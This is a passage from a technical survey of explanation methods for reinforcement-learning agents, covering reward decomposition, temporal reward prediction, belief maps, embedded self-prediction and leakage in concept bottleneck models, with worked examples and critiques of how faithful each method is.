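Positive differences are reasons for choosing A, and negative ones are reasons against it. The differences are easy to read with four reward types, but the Dota 2 agent's reward had more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore defined a *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX), which has a positive set and a negative set.

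The positive set is the smallest group of advantages whose sum exceeds the sum of all the drawbacks. The drawbacks of A add up to 3.5, and goal alone contributes +4, so the positive set contains only goal. If several groups of the same size qualify, the rule takes the one with the largest sum.

The negative set shows why the explanation needs every advantage in the positive set. It is the smallest group of drawbacks that outweighs the total of the positive set without its smallest advantage. In the example, removing goal leaves nothing, so either drawback would be enough, and the rule picks the larger one, crash. The explanation is that A's progress towards the goal outweighs its drawbacks, of which the risk of crashing is the critical one.

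The negative set is more informative when the positive set has several members. Suppose the differences were +2.5 for goal, +2 for speed, −3 for crash and −0.5 for fuel. Neither advantage alone outweighs the combined disadvantages of 3.5, so the positive set contains both. Removing speed leaves 2.5, which crash alone outweighs, so the negative set contains only crash. The explanation is that the agent needed both advantages to make up for the crash risk.

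These claims are easy to test when the agent acts on the sum. Without the goal part, A in the original example would score −3 and B −0.5, so the agent would switch to B. The agent would still choose A without speed, when the totals would be 4 and 3.5, or without crash, when they would be 10 and 5.5. The goal part is therefore enough to outweigh the drawbacks and necessary for the choice.

An MSX gives reasons that are enough for the choice, but the choice may not depend on them. If A's advantage in speed were +3.9 instead of +1, the MSX would still contain only goal, even though removing goal would leave 3.9 against 3.5 and the agent would still choose A.

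Deleting a part also tests only the current choice, because the remaining estimates are still for an agent that later follows the policy it learned from all the rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that changing the weights of the parts doesn't show what to expect once the agent has retrained with the new weights.

### Why the total does not fix the parts

The agent compares only totals, so many different sets of parts would produce the same choice. Adding 5 to A's goal estimate and subtracting 5 from its crash estimate leaves its total at 6. The agent behaves as before, but the explanation now shows a much larger gain and risk. A shift in the other direction even swaps the reasons shown in the explanation.

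| A's estimates | Goal difference | Speed difference | Crash difference | Fuel difference | Main reason for A | Critical drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +4 | +1 | −3 | −0.5 | Goal | Crash |
| Goal +5, crash −5 | +9 | +1 | −8 | −0.5 | Goal | Crash |
| Goal −5, crash +5 | −1 | +1 | +2 | −0.5 | Crash | Goal |

Every row adds up to +1.5. In the last row, the agent appears to choose A to avoid crashing, even though this means giving up some progress. All three explanations are consistent, and the last would also pass the deletion test, because removing its crash part would make the agent switch to B. An engineer might notice that the last row gives A a crash value of +1, which is impossible if crashes can only subtract points, but the middle row has no such warning sign.

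Training each part on its own reward solves this problem. In drQ, the crash part learns only from crash penalties, so an estimate 5 points too low would conflict with the penalties the agent receives. The theorem therefore determines the parts once the designer has assigned each reward to a name.

How the reward is split affects how to read the bars. If a crash ends the episode, the agent also loses any reward it would have earned later by reaching the goal. This loss appears under "goal", so a small crash bar doesn't mean that crashing has little effect on the agent's total reward.

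Some methods receive only the total reward and have to learn the split themselves. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, note that the possible splits are endless. For example, each of n parts could receive 1/n of every reward, or one part could receive everything. To choose among them, they train a network to divide the reward and a separate policy to pursue each part. They then look for a split that maximises

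J = Σ_i U_i(π_i) − Σ_{i≠j} U_i(π_j)

where U_i(π_j) is the amount of part i that the policy for part j collects. The score is high when each policy collects plenty of its own part and little of the others.

Grimm and Singh tested this in a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner. One run with four parts gave each corner its own part, another put all four corners into one part, and a third put three corners together and left one separate. The first run had the highest score. In their experiments, they made four attempts at each decomposition and kept the one with the best score. This is a sensible way to find a tidy split, but the score measures how separately the rewards can be collected, not why any particular agent acted.

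Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that acts on the parts it discovers. Its network predicts a probability distribution of future reward for each part and combines these into a distribution for the total. Training fits the combined distribution to the observed reward, and an extra training term encourages the parts to favour different actions.

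When the reward in the submarine game Seaquest was split into two parts, one part was larger when the submarine surfaced to drop off divers and refill its oxygen, and the other was larger when it shot sharks. A policy that followed only the shark part soon ran out of oxygen. Since the full agent chooses actions by the sum of the parts, this is good evidence that they influence its behaviour in different ways. The evidence for the labels is weaker, because the researchers chose the number of parts in advance and watched the game before naming them. They call the individual sub-rewards "arbitrary" because the agent observes only the full reward.

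### Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three update rules in Cliffworld, a grid small enough for them to calculate the exact value of every part. The agent gains 10 points for gold, loses 10 for falling off a cliff, and gains 1 or 15 for reaching one of two treasures. Reaching a cliff, a monster or a treasure ends the episode. The best route goes around the cliffs to the larger treasure.

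At intervals during training, they took each agent's greedy policy, computed its exact parts and measured the average gap between these and the learned parts. The gap fell to nearly zero for the deep versions of drQ and drSARSA, and both found the best route. The gap stayed large for HRA, which did not find that route. The experiment supports the criticism of HRA but gives little reason to prefer drQ to drSARSA, even though training kept 10% exploration. It is also a mild test of neural networks, because each network was linear and received only the agent's position, with a separate input for every cell, so it could store values much as a table does.

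HRA's mistake was clear in one cell directly below the treasure. The agent should have moved up to collect the treasure, but it repeatedly moved right into a wall until the episode ended. Its gold part predicted extra gold for all three actions that kept the episode going, because a policy that maximized only gold could still collect some. Its treasure part predicted that the treasure would still be there afterwards. The agent collected neither, because the combined policy kept it at the wall.

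Juozapaitis and colleagues call such explanations misleading, and they are misleading as forecasts. But the phantom gold does seem to be why the agent hit the wall. The treasure estimates were similar for all the actions, so without the gold part the agent would probably have moved up. HRA's bars can therefore show why the agent chose an action even when they are wrong about what will happen. With drQ's exact parts, the bars would show both correctly.

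The second test was Lunar Lander, in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. Landing safely earns 100 points, crashing loses 100, and firing the engines uses fuel. The agent also receives small shaping rewards, which guide learning, for its angle, speed, distance from the landing pad and whether its legs touch the ground. The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to land consistently, while HRA's policy kept getting worse.

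The explanations showed that the shaping rewards governed almost every decision of the two successful agents. In one state near the pad, Juozapaitis and colleagues expected the crash penalty to matter most, but the MSX contained speed and distance instead. HRA chose to leave its engines off and crash, and its bars showed that it was avoiding the penalties for fuel, speed and instability. These examples are plausible, but the researchers had no exact values for this task, so they could not check the bars' sizes as they had in Cliffworld.

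Separate parts did expose one error that a total would have hidden. Some of HRA's parts had large positive values even though they could only lose points. The researchers traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. Adam could produce small positive values early in training, which later updates amplified.

Even correct reward parts don't show how the network recognises what it is pursuing. A network could learn the value of a door by detecting the lamp that always stands beside it, and the part would still be named "door". Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that reward parts do not reveal cause and effect inside the agent's neural network. They add a method for finding the features of the state that lead to the agent's actions and rewards.

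### What people learn from the bars

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether reward bars help people understand agents. They trained four agents to drive on a simulated highway, each with different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. For example, the "Good Citizen" received 3, 1 and 8 points respectively, and "Fast and Furious" received 5, 8 and 1. They also trained three Pacman agents, each preferring one of normal pills, power pills or blue ghosts.

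Participants saw a selection of situations each agent faced and judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent between them. Some saw situations that an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS had picked because the choice of action mattered a lot, and others saw a random sample. Within each group, some participants also saw the reward bars. After screening, 127 participants remained for the highway and 159 for Pacman.

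The bars helped in both games, with a statistically significant improvement in the highway game (p between 0.014 and 0.018) and a clearer one in Pacman (p < 0.001). HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only when there were no bars. For the "Fast and Furious" agent, whose two largest rewards were close (8 and 5), participants shown random situations succeeded 18% of the time without bars and 44% with them. Participants given both HIGHLIGHTS and bars succeeded 55% of the time, although the margins of error overlap. People who saw the bars did better than people who watched the HIGHLIGHTS videos, but did not report more confidence or satisfaction.

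This shows that people can read an agent's priorities from the bars when the researchers have set those priorities through the rewards, but not that the bars gave the reasons for individual actions. The Pacman test was also partly circular, because Septon and colleagues worked out the right answers by watching the agents' actions and Q-values, and the participants' bars displayed the same kind of Q-values. They used this method because the maze contains so many normal pills that the size of each reward doesn't determine what an agent prefers.

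The agents also learned with HRA's rule, so each bar showed the reward expected if the agent pursued that reward alone from the next step. Septon and colleagues write that the values reflect the agent's "true decision-making policy". The values did determine the agent's choices, but they need not match the rewards it went on to collect. The Pacman bars covered only the chosen action, so participants couldn't tell whether a tall bar was just as tall for the other actions. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the groups with bars saw still images and the others saw videos.

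### Explaining a finished controller

Retraining an agent with separate rewards isn't always practical. A company that runs a video service may not want to risk worse performance just to get explanations. In *CrystalBox*, Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024) leave the agent as it is and train a separate model to predict the parts of its future reward. They tested this on one agent that picks the quality of streamed video and another that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. The video agent's reward has parts for picture quality, changes in quality and stalling.

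CrystalBox replays recorded network conditions, lets the controller act in them and adds up the later rewards of each type. It trains a model to predict these sums from an action and the controller's internal representation of the state. Some replays begin with an action the controller would not normally take, so the model also learns about alternatives. In one example, the controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another with a very similar history. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would cause stalling in the first state but not in the second.

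Patel and colleagues measure "fidelity" as the gap between these predictions and the rewards the controller collects under new recorded conditions. CrystalBox had smaller errors than two methods that estimate the future by sampling from past recordings, both for the controller's own actions and for alternatives. It also answered in under 10 milliseconds, while sampling took 50 to 250. These are good results for forecasting, but a controller that chose medium quality because of an irrelevant feature would earn the same later rewards and get the same explanation.

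In an experiment that bears more directly on causes, Patel and colleagues examined a video controller that lowered the quality even when conditions looked good. CrystalBox attributed most of these drops to the stalling penalty. When the researchers reduced the penalty's weight from 100 to 25 or 10, the controller made fewer such drops, and stalling was less often the main reason for them. This supports the idea that training with the penalty made the controller cautious, though it doesn't show what the controller computed at any given drop.

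Patel and colleagues also tried training the explanation model together with the internet controller by adding the two errors. When the explanation's error had a large weight, the controller performed worse and the explanations did not improve. When the weight was small, the controller was almost as good as one trained alone, but the explanations were worse. They suggest that the future rewards are noisy and change as the policy does, which makes them hard to learn while training the policy.

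A language model can also split the reward. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses several copies of GPT-4.1 to answer questions about a trained controller. One copy reads the reward code and rewrites it to return named parts. Others check the code, correct errors and describe the results in words. The system then runs a simulation from the current state and shows how much of each part arrives at each moment.

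The test controller pumped water between four tanks to keep the two lower ones at set levels. Its reward was already a sum of three terms, one for the level error in each lower tank and one for abrupt changes in pumping, so the split was easy to find. If the terms interacted, the language model could split the reward in more ways, and checking that the parts add up would not reveal a poor split.

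The accuracy figures for TalkToAgent mostly measure parts of the system other than the reward splits. GPT-4.1 matched 97.5% of 90 questions to the right type of explanation when its instructions included a few examples. The researchers also counted how often the system failed to write working code for alternative policies. They judged the reward splits only through examples, such as one in which the controller first corrected the level in one tank and later the levels in both. The numbers in these splits come from a simulation, so they describe what follows from the action, not how the controller chose it.

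### When the critic does not choose the action

The tests that delete a part from the sum rely on an agent that picks the action with the highest total, which actor-critic agents do not do. MacGlashan and colleagues split the critic in soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for continuous actions in which the actor learns to produce actions that the critic rates highly. Their version, SAC-D, gives the critic one output per reward part and trains the actor on the sum. With two changes to the training procedure, SAC-D performed as well as SAC across eight simulated control tasks.

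There is no short list of actions to compare here, so they measure the *influence* of each part on the action. They calculate how the critic's total would change if the action changed slightly, both with and without part i, and take the size of the difference:

I_i = λ ‖∇_a Q(s, a) − ∇_a Q_¬i(s, a)‖

Here Q_¬i is the total without part i, λ is a step size and ∇_a is the slope with respect to the action. The other parts cancel out, so a part's influence depends only on its weight and how steeply its value changes with the action. A part that is large but almost the same for every action has little influence, so this measure avoids the problem with the tall Pacman bars.

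In a task where a two-legged robot must cross obstacles, the reward for moving forward usually had more influence than the penalty for falling, but the penalty had more when the robot was about to fall into a pit. Early in training, the penalty had the most influence, and many robots stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the penalty was discouraging the robots from trying to walk, so they started new robots with a very small penalty and raised it gradually. These robots made more early progress over ten runs, confirming the prediction drawn from the explanation.

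However, influence measures the direction in which the critic would push the action. The actor's output may not have changed in that direction, because the actor learns from the critic in small steps over many states and can run without the critic after training.

*RAISE* (2026) measures how often an actor and a split critic disagree. It trains an actor to reach a goal between two cliffs while an adversary disturbs its movements. The explanation compares the actor's choice with an ordinary policy's, trained without the adversary, using the critic's estimates for falling, reaching the goal and distance. In 35 to 45% of the states the actor visited, the critic gave the ordinary policy's action the higher total. The method can't give a reason for the actor's choice in those states, a problem that doesn't arise for an agent that always picks the action with the highest total.

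In 70 to 85% of these disagreements, the two totals differed by 5% or less. In the rest, which made up roughly 5 to 14% of all visited states, the critic rated the other action higher by more than 5%. *RAISE* suggests that errors in the learned estimates and unfamiliar states partly cause the disagreements. Actors and critics can also disagree in games such as CoinRun. The figures come from one simple task, but they show that a critic's parts can't be assumed to explain an actor's choice, even in the setting where both were trained.

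The connection is even weaker in methods such as PPO, which train the actor mainly on the rewards that followed its actions. When designers split PPO's critic, as in *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning*, the parts can estimate how much of each reward the robot will receive from its current state. But these estimates don't depend on which action it takes there, so they don't provide the separate values for each action that a reward difference explanation compares.

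## Predicting what the agent expects to happen

Reward parts show what rewards an agent expects, but not the events that would lead to them. The warehouse robot's 5.9 for turning left could mean that it is certain to reach the charger in five steps (10 × 0.9⁵) or that it has an 81% chance of reaching it in three (0.81 × 10 × 0.9³). Some explanation heads predict those events. Saulières counts 31 works that explain actions through expected outcomes, fewer than for any other way of explaining actions. About half of them predict future states.

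This kind of head can forecast what will happen, or it can reconstruct the futures that went into the agent's value estimate. The two differ when the agent is mistaken, as the robot was about the locked door.

### What a single value leaves out

Yau and colleagues argue that nobody can recover the futures an agent expects from its values after training. Their proof uses a small task in which the agent makes two moves, each up or down. Two moves up earn 2 points, two moves down also earn 2, and either mixed route earns 1. With no discounting, a trained agent's Q-value is 2 for both opening moves, whether it will go up twice or down twice. The same ambiguity can arise in any task with more than one best policy.

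The argument is correct about a single value, but a trained agent has more than one. Suppose it moves up first. Its Q-values at the upper position are 2 for up and 1 for down, so it will move up again. Anyone who can run the agent in a simulator can trace its route this way. Kim and colleagues do this in TalkToAgent, which needs a simulator but no retraining. The claim by Yau and colleagues that "no post-hoc method could generate such explanations" therefore holds only for methods that use nothing but values.

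They don't rely on simulation because it shows what the agent will do now, whereas they want the futures that shaped its Q-values during training. In one experiment, they trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded play. The agent came to overestimate its risk of going over 21, so it stopped drawing cards too early. Simulating new hands would reveal the true risk, not the mistaken estimate that made the agent cautious. Recovering that estimate requires information from training, but not necessarily a head that learns alongside the agent, because someone who had saved every training step could replay the training later.

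### Recording expected visits

The belief map stores that information as training goes along. For each state and action, it holds a table of how often the agent can expect to visit every other combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. Its update copies the one for Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

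Here H is the map, and 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. Both updates use the same experience, the same step size α and the same next action a′, which is the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose the robot stands next to the door, and stepping through it earns 10 points and ends the episode. Both tables start at zero and α is 0.5. After one attempt, the Q-value is 5 and the map's entry for the door is 0.5. After two attempts, they are 7.5 and 0.75. The true number of visits is 1, so the map doesn't describe the world accurately yet. But it matches the agent's Q-value, which is too low for the same reason.

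Yau and colleagues prove that this match holds at every step of training. Multiplying each entry x of the map by the reward R(x) for that state and action, and adding up the results, gives the Q-value:

Σ_x H(s, a)[x] · R(x) = Q(s, a)

The proof is by induction. Both sides are zero at the start. If they are equal before an update, multiplying the map's update by the rewards turns 1(s, a) into r and H(s′, a′) into Q(s′, a′), which gives the update for Q. The theorem assumes that the same action in the same state always earns the same reward. That assumption fails in blackjack, so the researchers added separate states for winning, drawing, losing and going bust.

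The first step of the proof fails for deep networks because their random initial weights make the two sides unequal. Training can bring the two sides closer, but the map and the Q-values still come from separate networks with separate errors. Yau and colleagues warn that the map could attribute the wrong intention to a deep Q-network. In their version of CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the Q-network receives four measurements. The map's network receives only the coarse bin, out of 162, that those measurements fall into, so it can't reproduce any distinction the Q-network makes within a bin.

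Even for tables, the equation places few limits on the map. Walking along a corridor earns nothing, so the expected visits to every tile there could change without changing the total. In the two-move task, a map for going up twice and a map for going down twice both give 2. The equation therefore holds for both of the futures that the proof was meant to tell apart. The update rule separates them, since it follows the same transitions and next actions that trained the Q-values. The researchers checked their code by confirming that the equation held numerically, but this check could miss an error in any state without a reward.

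Their examples still show what a belief map adds. In blackjack, when the agent held a hand worth 10 against a dealer's 7, the map showed it drawing until it reached a high total, with a peak at 20. In Taxi, where a car collects a passenger and drives to a destination, the map at first overlaid several routes and then narrowed to one. At one point the two best actions led to different but equally good routes, an actual example of the ambiguity in the proof.

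The agent never uses the map, and Yau and colleagues do not claim that it explains the internal computation. A Q-learning agent need not represent future states. The map reconstructs the futures that the agent's training averaged over. It also becomes large quickly. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so a full map has nine million entries. The researchers suggest predicting a small set of named concepts instead, such as whether a chess piece will be pinned.

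### When each reward should arrive

A much smaller output is enough to show when an agent expects its rewards. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, introduced temporal reward decomposition (TRD), which splits a Q-value by time step. Their example is a drone with two paths. The lower path has four coins worth 1 point each, and the upper path ends at a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the predictions are:

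| Path | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The totals don't show that one path gives its reward in parts and the other all at once. The split also gives a reason for the drone's preference that anyone can check. Both paths earn 4 points, so the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner and later rewards are discounted.

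In a TRD agent, the network predicts each of the next N rewards separately and outputs one more number for all later rewards. The agent adds these up for each action and picks the action with the highest total. As with named reward parts, different predictions can add up to the same total. Towers and colleagues trained the network on the total alone, with the usual Q-learning error, and the outputs did not converge to the correct rewards. That error can't correct a network that assigns a coin's points to the wrong step, because the total stays the same.

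Each output therefore has its own training target. A reward due in five steps will be due in four once the agent has moved, so the five-step output learns from the four-step output for the next state. The output for the immediate reward learns from the reward itself. In long tasks, one output can cover several steps, which keeps the network small but makes the timing less precise.

The researchers tested this on Atari games by training new networks to take over from existing deep Q-networks. Each new network learned from a million steps of the existing network's recorded play and then from four million steps of its own. The scores below come from one run per game, using networks with outputs for the next 25 rewards.

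| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Other settings, with three runs each, also came close to the original agents' scores. Splitting the value by time slowed training in these games by only about 10%, from 274 to 248 steps per second.

The retrained agent is still a new agent. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) suggests that it can either replace the original or explain it, because the two have similar Q-values. If it replaces the original, its predictions add up to the Q-values it acts on, so changing them can change its action. If it only explains the original, it is a separate model that imitates that agent. Similar Q-values don't guarantee that the two agents act for the same reasons. A robot that follows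 the door and one that follows the lamp also have similar values and scores as long as the two objects stay together.

The evidence that individual predictions are right is mainly examples. The agent predicted rewards every eight or nine steps in Space Invaders and about every 15 in Breakout, which fits how often a player can hit something. In Seaquest, it predicted a reward sooner if it fired than if it waited, but its later predictions were the same either way. These patterns make sense, but an outside forecaster who knew the game could have made the same predictions.

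Knowing when rewards will come may also reveal little about what they are for. Towers asked 100 people to identify which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. Those who read a language model's summary of the predicted rewards were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was 53.0% with videos of the agent's behavior in similar past situations. The summaries may account for part of the difference, since participants did not see the predictions directly.

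### Forecasting for a finished policy

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict outcomes without changing the agent. Temporal policy decomposition (TPD) takes a finished policy and estimates the probability that an event will happen exactly h steps after a given action. It first learns the expected total within each time limit, then subtracts each total from the next. For example, if the robot makes an average of 0.2 deliveries within four steps and 0.7 within five, the chance of a delivery on the fifth step is 0.5.

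The method can learn from exploratory behavior, so it also covers actions the policy doesn't choose. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that totals stored in a table converge to the correct values if the data keep covering every state and action and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

They tested TPD on a version of Taxi with limited fuel and traffic that blocks 10% of moves. In one position with 10 units of fuel, the policy was likely to collect the passenger after four or five steps and finish after nine or ten. With 9 units, it was likely to refuel first and collect the passenger no earlier than step 18. A user could see the policy's refuelling threshold from this, but not from either Q-value.

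The task was small enough to compute the exact probabilities. For every type of event, the mean squared error was below 0.001, partly because most events are very unlikely at most steps. The largest errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy chose and reached 0.78 for actions it did not choose. Ruggeri and colleagues call the explanations "reliable and trustworthy", which is fair on average. But an explanation of why the taxi went south instead of east depends on the forecast for going east, and one large error there could reverse the comparison.

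The system calculates the chance that the episode has ended as whatever probability remains after the other events. The estimates for those events start at zero and tend to be too low, which makes the remainder too high. The researchers therefore label it "terminated/unknown".

TPD recovers expected futures from a policy that has finished training, so it is a counterexample to a broad reading of the proof about values. These futures are forecasts, however. If TPD were trained on rooms with a locked door, it would predict that the robot never gets through. A belief map saved from the original training would still show the robot passing through the door, in line with its outdated Q-value, though neither output affects where the robot walks.

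### Choosing actions through predictions

Embedded self-prediction (ESP) makes the agent depend on its predictions. Its general value functions have the same form as a Q-value but add up any measurable quantity f:

Q_f(s, a) = expected sum of γᵗ f_t after taking a in s and then following the policy

When f is one type of reward, this is one component of a decomposed Q-value. A belief map is a collection of these functions, one for visits to each state-action pair.

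*What's a Good Prediction?* (2020) separates the choices that determine what such a function predicts from those that affect only how the agent learns it. It also discusses how hard it is to judge whether the resulting prediction is good. In an explanation, the label "fuel" therefore describes what a designer wanted the network to predict, but doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct.

The combiner, C, turns the prediction network's outputs for an action into its Q-value:

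Q(s, a) = C(Q_f1(s, a), Q_f2(s, a), …)

Lin and colleagues train the two networks on different errors. The predictions move towards f + γ Q_f(s′, a′), the quantity just observed plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The combiner moves towards r + β Q(s′, a′), the usual target for reward, with its own discount factor β. In both targets, a′ is the next action with the highest combined value.

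This arrangement is circular because the predictions describe the agent's own future behavior, which depends on the predictions. To keep learning stable, the targets come from an older copy of the networks that changes only gradually or at intervals. For a version that uses tables, Lin and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the best one and that the predictions become as accurate as desired if the copy stays fixed for long enough between updates. The proof also requires the predictions to carry enough information for the combiner to tell apart any two situations that should have different values. It does not extend to neural networks.

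The researchers trained neural ESP agents on CartPole, Lunar Lander and Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft 2. In Tug of War, players buy buildings that send troops along two lanes towards the enemy's bases. Over ten runs per task, ESP agents matched ordinary deep Q-networks in CartPole and Lunar Lander. In Tug of War they did as well or better, and an agent that predicted 17 quantities won nearly every game.

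A control network had the same structure as ESP but was trained on reward alone, so its 17 middle outputs had no assigned meaning. It consistently failed to learn the game. With 131 middle outputs it did learn, though more slowly than ESP. Seventeen outputs were apparently enough to play well, but the network did not learn to use them from reward alone. Training the predictions therefore helped create the policy as well as explain it.

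To check accuracy, Lin and colleagues ran simulations from a set of test states and compared the accumulated totals with the network's predictions. The average error was small by the end of training in all three tasks. In CartPole, it started low because early agents dropped the pole almost at once and their short futures were easy to predict, then rose sharply before falling. The test states came from the agent's own play, so the results apply to situations it normally reaches.

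The examples include bad decisions, which are a useful test because an explanation that was only plausible would tend to make the agent look sensible. In CartPole, an agent close to the left edge pushed further left. Its explanation gave most weight to keeping the pole upright and too little to the edge. In Tug of War, an agent with enough money to defend its bottom base bought a single building and lost. Its predictions correctly showed that buying more would protect the base, but the combiner put more value on future damage in the top lane. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a plan to save money for the top lane, but the numbers directly support only the claim that predicted top-lane damage outweighed defending the base.

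### Dividing the credit

When the combiner is a weighted sum, the contribution of each prediction is easy to calculate. Multiply the difference between two actions by the weight. A neural combiner has no fixed weights, because the effect of one prediction can depend on the others. Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that moves gradually from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the chosen one and averages the combiner's sensitivity along the way:

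θ_i = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂x_i (x_b + t(x_a − x_b)) dt

Here x_a and x_b are the predictions for the chosen and rejected actions. The weights then satisfy

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σ_i θ_i (x_a,i − x_b,i)

and the researchers call any explanation that satisfies this identity sound. In practice they approximate the integral in 30 steps.

Suppose the robot's combiner multiplies predicted deliveries by predicted spare battery. For turning left, the predictions are 4 and 3, so the value is 12. For turning right, they are 2 and 1, so the value is 2. Each prediction differs by 2 between the two turns. As the predictions change from those for turning right to those for turning left, the value's sensitivity to deliveries equals the spare battery, which rises from 1 to 3 and averages 2. Deliveries therefore get 2 × 2 = 4 points of credit. The sensitivity to spare battery averages 3, so spare battery gets 3 × 2 = 6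 points. The credits add up to 10, the difference between the two values.

Changing the predictions one at a time would divide the credit differently.

| How the predictions change | Credit for deliveries | Credit for battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together (integrated gradients) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Deliveries first, then battery | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Battery first, then deliveries | 6 | 4 | 10 |

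Every row is sound by the definition, but the last one makes deliveries the main reason. Integrated gradients are a sensible convention for choosing among these splits, but they don't reveal a division of credit that already existed inside the agent. The same applies to the minimal sufficient explanations that Lin and colleagues build from these contributions.

The identity also doesn't establish that the agent used the predictions. If a separate model predicted different fuel use for two actions, someone could choose a weight that turned this difference into the exact gap between the actions' Q-values, even if the agent had never received the predictions. ESP guarantees that the agent uses its predictions because the combiner has no other input, so every preference must come from differences between the predictions. This structure also lets an experimenter test the explanation by replacing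 left's predicted spare battery with right's and checking whether the robot still turns left. It would, by 4 to 2, so the battery mattered but the choice did not depend on it alone.

An explanation can be sound even when the network's predictions are inaccurate. If the network wrongly predicts that the left aisle needs no fuel, the agent may turn left for that reason, and the explanation will faithfully report the mistaken prediction. A harder problem arises when a prediction is accurate but the combiner uses it for something other than what its label describes.

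### What a labelled number can carry

Suppose both aisles require 5 units of fuel. The network predicts 5.01 when the door is on the left and 5.02 when it is on the right. Both predictions are almost perfect estimates of fuel, yet a combiner could use the last digit to determine where the door is. The explanation would then attribute the robot's turn to "fuel" and satisfy the soundness identity exactly, even though fuel did not influence the turn.

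The convergence theorem for ESP does not exclude this. It requires predictions that let the combiner distinguish situations with different values, whatever the predictions are labelled. As an extreme case, suppose the predictions have a discount factor of zero and one of the predicted quantities is a serial number for each state and action. The combiner could then look up the right value for each serial number, and its explanations would be sound but useless.

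Researchers have studied the problem mostly in image classifiers called concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people have named, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then choose a category using only those predictions. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) says leakage occurs when the predicted values contain information beyond the probability that a concept is present. A user then can't read a value of 0.7 as a 70% chance that the concept is present.

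*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

where C_i is the true concept, Ĉ_i is the model's representation of it, and Y is the category. I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The representation then reveals more about the answer than the concept itself could. A representation can also leak information about other concepts. This definition allows for ordinary correlations. True fuel use may say a lot about the distance to the door, and a combiner that uses this relationship is not exploiting a leak.

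*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that a representation can predict its concept accurately and still encode other information. Some models round each prediction to yes or no before using it, which leaves less room for extra information. This is less practical for quantities such as fuel use or distance, where the amount matters.

ESP has some protection against leakage because the reward error never changes the prediction network. In a jointly trained bottleneck, errors in the final answer push the concept predictions to carry any information that helps. But *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that earlier studies found leakage in both joint training and sequential training, where the concept predictor learns before the classifier. In one of its illustrations, concepts that were uninformative about the answer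 still led to high accuracy. ESP's combiner could therefore still use any extra information that the predictions already carry.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests for leaks. The first shuffles the concepts, which should reduce a classifier that relies on their meaning to guessing (10% accuracy on one image set and 1% on the other). The second replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should leave accuracy unchanged or improve it. If accuracy falls, the classifier was using something in the predictions besides the concepts. The paper's own model passed both tests. An older model that takes continuous concept activations as input leaked strongly.

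*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) measured how much a classifier improved when given correct concept values and how much it worsened when given deliberately incorrect ones. A model that bypasses its concepts should respond less to both. The paper treats this as evidence of how responsive the model is to its concepts, not as a direct measurement of leakage, and the same caution applies to agents.

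### Bottlenecks inside policies

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) puts a concept bottleneck inside a policy. Each agent estimates facts such as its own position and its teammate's, and chooses an action from those estimates alone. PPO trains the whole network on the reward error plus a weighted concept error. Reward can therefore change the concept estimates, which makes these policies more exposed to leakage than ESP.

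In a cooking game for two agents, the researchers overwrote all of an agent's estimates about its teammate. The team's reward collapsed when one agent cooked and the other delivered the food, but did not fall when each agent worked alone on its own side of the kitchen. This is strong evidence that the estimates affect behavior in the first team but not in the second. The test does not show whether the agents use a number labelled "teammate's position" only for that position, because overwriting the number also removes any other information it carries.

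Substituting true values for the estimates, as in the image tests, would be a better test of meaning. If reward fell, the cause could be a leak, but the policy could also have adapted to the usual errors in its own estimates.

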